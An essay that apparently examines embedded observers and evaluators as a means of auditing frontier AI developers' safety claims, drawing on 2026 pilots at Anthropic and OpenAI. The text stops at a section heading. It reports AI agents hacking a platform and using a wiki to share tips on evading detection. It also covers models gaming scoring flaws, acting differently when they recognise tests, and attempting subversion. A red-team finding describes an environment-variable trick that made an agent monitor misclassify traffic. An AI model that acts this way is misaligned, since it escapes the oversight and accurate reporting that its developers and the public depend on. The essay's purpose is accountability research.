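# Embedded independent observation as a way to audit AI developers' safety practices

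## What embedded observation is and why it is proposed for AI developers

In embedded observation, outsiders study an organisation by working inside it, usually for weeks or months, and report what they see. Social scientists have used the method in factories, police forces and scientific laboratories for about a century. In 2026 it became a serious proposal for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, because the public has few other ways to find out whether those companies keep their safety promises.

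Most of what outsiders know about safety at an AI developer comes from the developer itself, which writes the policies, runs most of the tests and publishes the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issues reports on its models and their risks that run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took that line as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. Some omissions have good reasons. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of what the company knows would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. But outside readers can't tell whether the company left something out for reasons like these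 or because the omission was convenient.

Outside testers also depend on what the developer provides. Some get no access to a model before its release, some get less than a week, and others get more than twenty working days. The think tank IAPS argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that even established groups such as METR and Apollo Research lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

### One promise, checked three ways

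A safety claim is a checkable statement by a developer about its models, safeguards or conduct. For example, a company might claim, "We release no model before we have reviewed its safety tests."

A document audit checks written policies, records and reports against a standard or a stated commitment. If a company had promised to sign off on safety tests before each release, for example, the auditor would ask for the release policy, the test report and the sign-off form, then compare the date of the signature with the date of the release. The dates would show whether the company signed off in time, but not whether the person who signed had read the report or could have stopped the release.

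A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might run the released model through a set of hacking tasks and compare its scores with those in the company's report. A large gap would suggest that the company's reviewers missed something or never looked. But this is indirect evidence of whether the company kept its promise, because the model would behave the same way whether its reviewers were careful or lucky.

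The scores themselves need interpreting. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR first estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon", the length of task (measured in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability, at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those were excluded. Models may also notice that they are being tested. When Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. More generally, Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating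 them.

Embedded observation would place an observer inside the company before the review began. The observer would sit in on the meeting, note when the test results arrived and who had read them, and ask the engineers afterwards what would have made them delay the launch. The results might arrive the evening before a launch the company has already announced, and the meeting might last ten minutes. The paperwork would be in order and the model may well be safe, but the observer would have learned something about the promised review that an auditor or evaluator would struggle to find out. However, observers see only the meetings they attend, and one hurried review is weak evidence that the others were hurried too.

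OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a particular test or measurement and "assessment" for a broader judgement that may also draw on document review, interviews and process review. Watching people work would fall under assessment, though OpenAI doesn't list it.

### Who counts as an embedded observer

An embedded observer may have a desk, a badge and much the same permissions as the staff, so is easy to confuse with an employee or a consultant. An employee sees as much or more, but the company controls their tasks, pay and prospects. A consultant is an outsider, but the client commissions the work and normally decides who reads the result. In practice, the distinction between consultants and independent observers is not always clear. Anthropic counts the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio, so the terms of the engagement probably matter more than the type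 of firm.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) offers banking as a precedent for embedded observation, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own employees. The comparison fits where the observers work, but it fits their authority much less well. Bank supervisors have legal backing, so a bank cannot remove them, whereas an AI developer that has admitted an evaluator voluntarily can later withdraw access.

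Whistleblowers are insiders who disclose wrongdoing without permission. The researcher Jacob Coxon came close to this in September 2026, resigning from Anthropic with a public warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Such insiders speak up when something has alarmed them, while an embedded observer is also present for routine work and can report that a procedure worked. Journalists publish without asking the company, which an observer may not be free to do, but they rely mostly on sources, documents and short visits and rarely get to watch a decision as it happens.

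An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Most so far are technical specialists, who mainly study models and systems, including what a model does under test, whether a monitor catches what it should, and what happened during a training run. An embedded social scientist would study people and decisions, including who can hold up a launch, what counts as a good enough result when the deadline is close, and what happens to a colleague who says a result isn't good enough. Researchers usually study such questions through ethnography, the long first-hand study of a group through observation, conversation and field notes. To measure how often something happens, they use systematic observation, in which trained observers record sampled events on a fixed form.

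The 2026 proposals cover both assessing models and observing how people work, but they mostly describe evaluators with technical skills. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations, extends the job to companies' "training, deployment, oversight, operational, and safeguard practices". Much of that concerns how people behave at work, but the signatories want every evaluating organisation to have deep technical expertise, and Anthropic looks first for skill in assessing the capabilities of frontier models.

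This preference is sound because an observer who can't read a training log may miss an important remark in a meeting. But engineers have no special training in finding out why, for example, nobody objected when a team switched off a monitor. The letter allows for a mixed team, since it also calls for several organisations with different viewpoints and areas of expertise.

### Where the method comes from

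The factory studies began in 1924 at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment plant near Chicago, as experiments on whether better lighting raised output. By the early 1930s the researchers had turned to simply watching people work. For about six months an observer sat in a room with fourteen men who wired and soldered switching equipment. The men had their own idea of a fair day's work and pressured anyone who went far above it. The output they reported, which went into management's records, was steadier than the output the researchers counted. The plant also gave its name to the Hawthorne effect, the concern that people may work differently because someone is studying them. Researchers call this reactivity, and it remains a concern about the method.

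Police research followed in the 1950s and 1960s. Observers who accompanied American police found that officers often chose not to make arrests the law allowed, a habit that arrest records could not reveal. In 1966 the sociologist Albert Reiss sent 36 observers out with patrols in Boston, Chicago and Washington to record each encounter in a standard format, so that researchers could count what the observers saw. The laboratory studies of the 1970s most closely resemble what people now propose for AI companies. The French sociologist Bruno Latour spent almost two years in a hormone research laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and in 1979 he and Steve Woolgar published *Laboratory Life*, an account of how scientists there turned messy results and informal arguments into published facts. Latour and Woolgar thought an outsider was less likely to take the scientists' own explanations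 for granted, but Latour's lack of training in the field also left him poorly placed to judge whether the science was any good.

### How 2026 made the question practical

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei later described the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to break into the system grading its performance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers found an earlier incident OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions and detection. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents of their own.

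The wiki matters more to the case for observers than the larger breach does. The public learned of it because researchers happened to find it, and anyone relying on OpenAI's own disclosures would have missed it. An outside observer working inside the company might have heard of it and, with the right to report incidents, might have told someone. But the observer could also have missed it.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing the pace at which AI models improve. He made embedded evaluators the first of three steps because, he argued, a promise to slow down means little unless somebody can verify it. Anthropic immediately committed to that step. Nolan reports that the evaluators would be permanent, with the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Amodei also urged governments to require the same of other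 frontier companies. He is an interested party, since he heads a company that would be observed and that competes with the others he wanted to bind.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also voiced support within days. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, dated 18 September, welcomed their posts as calls for embedding and set out conditions that would make it credible, including editorial control for the evaluators, protection from retaliation, narrow non-disclosure agreements and private conversations with relevant staff. The signatories presented embedding as a complement to wider public transparency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessment in general can complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving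 a METR team employee-like access.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, between the letter and that announcement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, though the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page text. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that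 AI firms should police themselves.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves a company a lot of choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) claims that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his own, but the third layer, as Mascellino describes it, does not specify whether the auditor or evaluator would work inside the company, for how long, or with what access. A company could probably satisfy it with a document audit. Amodei's own outline for legislation has one principle for testing and auditing and a separate one for embedded evaluators.

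The December follow-up was narrower still. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording no longer mentions evaluators, and it covers the safety of models but not the company's conduct. By 31 January 2027, the companies are also to have minimum internal standards for their controls and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

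## The first embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had a team inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Amodei published his September essay. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These arrangements are probably the closest anyone has come to embedded observation of an AI developer, but the assessors work mainly on models and data and rarely watch people make decisions.

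### From reading documents to working inside

At the start of 2026, METR mostly reviewed reports written by others. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. This was a document audit, but METR had better documents than the public gets, because Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report and some other material.

METR next ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then published a joint report that did not need the companies' approval.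 However, any company could have left partway through, for any reason, without METR telling the public. METR conceded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

An Anthropic employee had separately started a collaboration with METR on an embedded red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. By the summer, METR had read Anthropic's private documents, used its internal models and tested its defences, but it hadn't yet spent months there on a single question.

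### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may improve them faster than anyone can test them. Many in the field worry that this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the evidence was numerical. Anthropic provided figures on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area of work and the benchmark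 scores of internal models, along with its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts for a future model. The team also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR called the access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

For this assessment, METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In October the press reported that METR had employee-level access to Anthropic's models, which might wrongly suggest that the team worked with unreleased ones. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although it gave METR more than METR had expected.

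Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its rate in the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear right answer. METR considered the figure very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true one were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

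The interval understates how uncertain the result is because it leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of method. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The newest models also score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, which leaves less room to measure further gains. Some acceleration looks likely on this evidence, but the public part of it isn't enough to tell a modest speed-up from a very large one.

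Inside access gave a clearer view of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that adding internal models' scores to the graph undermines an argument that could be made from released models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Brinsa considers the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the simplest and most useful facts. A model can be helping to build the next one inside the company before the public has heard of it, and some models never go on sale. METR needed the company's records to learn these dates, but an auditor with the same records could have learned them without working on site.

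METR was less sure about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

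Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check was the part of the plan most relevant to the company's conduct. A developer that says it takes safety seriously ought to be able to show what share of its computing power goes to safety work, and METR's report does not verify Anthropic's share.

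### Why asking staff isn't enough

The 80% figure depends on how people at Anthropic use AI in their work. Anthropic had already surveyed its staff about how they used Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, the company used the survey as part of its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model automating research and development.

In May METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. In a small sample, one answer can noticeably shift the result, and this error favored Anthropic's conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably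 have disagreed based on the report alone.

Readers of the public report could not have done the same checking. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied heavily on unpublished material, including the survey itself, internal research tests and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up, a problem that a bigger and better-worded survey would still have had. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source programmers believed afterwards that AI tools had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, when the tools had actually made the tasks take 19% longer. AI tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff in 2026, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

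Even an accurate answer can mislead, because a person's speed-up on one task is different from the company's overall speed-up. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments, reviewing results and agreeing with colleagues on what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the same work takes 55% of a week (5% for coding and 50% for everything else). The engineer can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up at coding, but the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster. If the extra code has to wait for the same computers, the company gains less than that.

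People asked "How much faster does AI make you?" will give answers that mix these two quantities, since some will think of the coding and others of the week. Survey researchers routinely deal with this by trying out questions on a few people first to learn how they interpret them, and by asking about a particular recent task instead of work in general. An observer could go further and record what a sample of engineers did in a sample of hours, including the waiting, which people tend to leave out when they describe their jobs. METR recommended different framing, a larger sample and finer answer options, which would help with the first difficulty. But nobody has published an observational record of how Anthropic's researchers spend their time, so the 80% figure remains an informed guess by people who saw much more than they could publish.

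### A threshold of two

Whether the true figure is slightly below or above two matters because Anthropic uses two as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the test is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

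In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a sentence it left out of the public version. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

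The public wording was defensible as a statement of the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it. A reader deciding whether to worry would have wanted to know both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

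By early November Anthropic had changed its position, stating in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

This is the best example so far of outsiders correcting the impression left by a safety claim, which they did by comparing two versions of a document. An observer might also have reported what neither version contains, such as who chose the public wording, whether anyone proposed a more cautious sentence, and why it was rejected. METR's published work doesn't establish the reason for the wording, which could be innocent. For instance, the drafters may have wanted a short summary and seen little difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2".

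### OpenAI's four pilots

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Agreements with assessors followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can get model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the staff responsible. The first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, before public release.

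Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who build them, has the largest team with a published size. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or on its successors. OpenAI wants them to test four claims:

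- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

The third claim is about what has happened inside the company, so Apollo will need records of internal use as well as tests. A search that finds no attempts would be weak support for this claim if OpenAI's monitors had missed some, so the fourth claim matters a great deal to the third. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of changes to training, behaviour flagged by its monitors, and access to researchers who can explain the material.

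The first of METR's two jobs is to look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR will look for problems including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records.

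The second job is another test of the monitors themselves, on which the two sides have only a preliminary agreement. METR and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to get past the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and they found vulnerabilities in the version that ran until 21 July. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its live systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified the repairs. The exercise checked a safeguard thoroughly, but it could not show how staff ordinarily respond when the monitor raises an alarm.

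Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff will have six weeks on site from early December. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal. They can also review selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

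Goodfire's role differs from those of the other embedded organisations. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The description fits, because Goodfire is helping OpenAI improve its training rather than telling the public whether the company's claims are true, though its work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

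There are no findings to weigh yet. Transluce was due to start only in early December, and Apollo's four months run into 2027.

### What "employee-like access" means

On 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many safety researchers say the November agreements fall well short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

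Under Apollo's agreement, its team can talk to employees on a list that OpenAI approves in advance. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An unlisted engineer worried about a training run would therefore have to raise it in front of the company, and many would probably keep quiet. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell assessors what they have missed, but a list drawn up in advance may leave out employees who could do this because nobody thought to include them.

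In defence of the programme, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting an official statement about things they learn informally. OpenAI has also presented the pilots as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But those commitments fall well short of what Altman asked for, and Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI left the September pledge out of its announcement because it was retreating from that pledge. Critics of the terms include former OpenAI safety researchers.

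Part of the problem is that nobody has defined the phrase. Most employees can use a range of internal tools without asking permission each time, approach colleagues with questions, and read discussions that nobody arranged for them to see. They also stay long enough to notice when something changes. But large companies limit what their own staff can open, so the phrase can't mean access to everything. By this standard, the OpenAI assessors have very little of an employee's freedom to look around, though they have sensitive technical material that many employees probably never see. That material may be enough for testing a model. Learning how the company behaves depends more on the freedom to look around, because observers can't request a document or conversation they don't know exists.

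The critics are right by the standard of Altman's words. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with them, stating that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo Research chose the cautious title "A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations" and describes its access as scoped. Less than two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had called for "employee-equivalent access". To OpenAI's credit, no law required it to let the assessors in, and they can say all this in public.

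Anthropic's use of the phrase needs the same scrutiny. The acceleration assessment started two months before the company announced METR's employee-like access and ended two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could refuse requests during the assessment, which METR calls a "high-access assessment". It is good evidence of what a cooperative company will show a small team with a well-defined question, but it did not test what permanent evaluators with an employee's freedom would find.

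### Who the assessors are

The people at all four organisations come mostly from machine learning and related fields, and their expertise is in testing models, analysing training data, probing monitors and interpreting the internals of neural networks. None of the arrangements is meant to study people at work, and none includes an ethnographer on a team.

Each organization asks questions that suit its expertise. Apollo studies what models attempt, METR what went wrong in a training run, and Transluce whether a set of tests is any good. METR's work at Anthropic came nearest to social science, since it used interviews, staff surveys and headcount data. But interviews record what people say about their work, usually afterwards and in a separate room. METR held about fifteen in eleven weeks, which is a reasonable number for explaining a set of figures but far too few for describing how a company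 makes decisions.

In its September essay, Apollo Research argued that a company's procedures, controls and norms can matter as much to safety as the model does, and gave the example of how a company responds to worrying model behaviour. Under the November terms, Apollo can examine the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged and ask approved researchers about it. The published terms do not provide for an assessor to be present when staff decide how to respond.

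## Which safety claims documents, model tests and observers can each check

Developers make several kinds of safety claim, and a method that works well for checking one kind can be nearly useless for another. How much assessors miss by not being present when staff act therefore depends on which kind of claim they are checking.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company uses AI agents for its own research and runs a monitor, a second system that raises an alert when an agent does something suspicious. The company might make four claims about this arrangement:

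- "Our agents don't try to evade the monitor" is a claim about what a model does.
- "An engineer must review every serious alert within a day" is a claim about what rules exist.
- "Our engineers do review those alerts within a day" is a claim about what staff do in practice.
- "We would halt a training run over a bad alert, even in the week before a launch" is a claim about how people decide under pressure.

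A phrase like "we monitor our agents closely" could mean any of these, and readers can easily mistake proof that a rule exists for proof that people follow it. Decisions under pressure are part of practice, but they deserve their own category because they are rare and a great deal depends on them. A company could review its alerts on time all year and still dismiss one on the only day when stopping would have had a downside for the company.

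| Kind of claim | Document audit | Model evaluation | Embedded observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model does | Shows which tests the company ran and reported. Misleads if the company leaves out bad results or weak methods. | Shows behaviour under test. Misleads if the model recognises the test or the tester fails to draw out what it can do. | Shows how staff ran and read the tests, but little about the model. An observer without technical training may accept a poor test. |
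| What rules exist | Shows the rules, their dates and who approved them. Misleads if the company hands over an old or incomplete set. | Shows almost nothing. | Shows which rules staff know and use. Misleads if the observer takes one team's version for the whole company's. |
| What staff do in practice | Shows what staff recorded. Misleads if people fill in forms out of habit or count the same thing differently. | Shows indirect traces, such as a flaw nobody fixed. A good result may be luck. | Shows the work itself, at the times and places observed. Misleads if people behave better in company or the team is untypical. |
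| How people decide under pressure | Shows the decision and the official reasons. Misleads if people keep the real argument out of writing. | Shows whether the model passes, but not why the company released it. | Shows the argument, including objections nobody wrote down. Misleads if the real discussion happens elsewhere, and fails if no hard decision comes up. |

Claims about safeguards, such as "the monitor catches most attempts at evasion", belong with claims about models, since testers check both in much the same way.

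Observing a developer's office cannot replace testing the model itself, but the model may behave differently outside the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this difference in OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed passages from o3's written reasoning in which it speculated about being in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. On the first pair of figures, taking the test results at face value would have understated the rate of covert actions by almost half. o3 is an old model, and rewriting a model's reasoning may disturb it in other ways, so the direction of the effect probably matters more than its size.

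Testers who read a model's reasoning can tell that it suspects a test only if it writes the suspicion down. In the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to have "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's internals as well as its answers. Social scientists would add little to that work.

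Company documents are weaker evidence about models, even when every number in them is right. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published test results as grounds for thinking their models safe, but usually didn't explain why the results, which often looked strong, pointed to safety. An observer could at least find out whether anyone inside the company had given that explanation.

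Being inside the company can matter even for a purely technical test of safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The tester found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A design document would have described how the engineers meant the monitor to work, and someone testing the model from outside would not have tested the monitor at all.

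### How far the current proposals reach

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" to mean any rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims that draws on deep access to non-public information, which includes more than checking documents. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

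At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor takes even less on trust. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, but Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

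AAL-1 therefore covers mostly what a model does. AAL-2 should also cover a company's rules and some of its practice, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how the company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. They warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from one component tested in isolation. The access they list includes model internals, computing budgets, governance records and staff interviews, but they don't mention watching anyone work. Claims about practice would rest on what people wrote down and what they told the auditor, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is a reason for caution about such answers.

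Apollo Research proposes going through a developer's safety claims one at a time. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify these claims and publish the result. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published a day later, set out an earlier version of the four claims in the OpenAI pilot and argued that any developer should be able to make them with confidence before going further.

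The advantage of this approach is that claims can be proved wrong. Evaluators can disprove "Subversion was never attempted during internal deployment" by finding one clear attempt, whereas almost nothing they find would disprove "we take subversion seriously."

All four of Apollo's claims concern models, training and detection. Checking whether training rewarded subversion requires looking at what staff did, but none of the claims covers what staff do after the monitor detects something. The method could easily include such claims, since "an engineer reviews every serious alert within a day" is just as falsifiable. The greater risk is that auditors will check only the listed claims. A company with a say in the wording could choose claims it already knows it can meet. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, which would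 be a partial remedy.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a narrower role for outsiders. Its member companies typically first assess what a model can do, then how well their safeguards work. Outside assessors can support both stages, but checking a company's conduct is left almost entirely to the company itself.

A company can check its own conduct through an internal audit department, which examines how the company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies have had such departments for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three levels. Model-level audits check dangerous capabilities and whether the tests for them are sound. System-level audits check whether controls such as access limits, logging and incident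 response work in live use. Governance-level audits check who has the authority to stop a release, how concerns reach them and whether the board oversees the process.

Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, because new models and new ways to bypass safeguards keep appearing. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting, because formal structures change slowly. This reasoning is more convincing for rules than for decisions under pressure, because a committee can keep its power to block a launch for years while its members' willingness to use it disappears in a month, for instance after a rival's release or a change of chair.

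Internal audit is probably the best of these proposals for checking rules, and its system-level work also covers much of what a company does in practice. Internal auditors should also be able to see more than most outsiders. But they report to the board, so the public would learn only what the company chose to pass on. A company can hire outside specialists for some of the work, which adds expertise and some independence, but the board still receives the report.

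Charnock and colleagues come closest to covering practice. They want embedded assessors to check both whether the monitor raises the right alerts and whether staff review and escalate them properly, and they list meetings and internal messaging channels among the possible sources. They also point out that people working on site can compare what the developer tells them with what they see. Nobody has made this comparison systematically at AI companies, so it is hard to say how often it would reveal a difference. Hospitals and police forces offer better evidence.

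### When observers compared the records with the work

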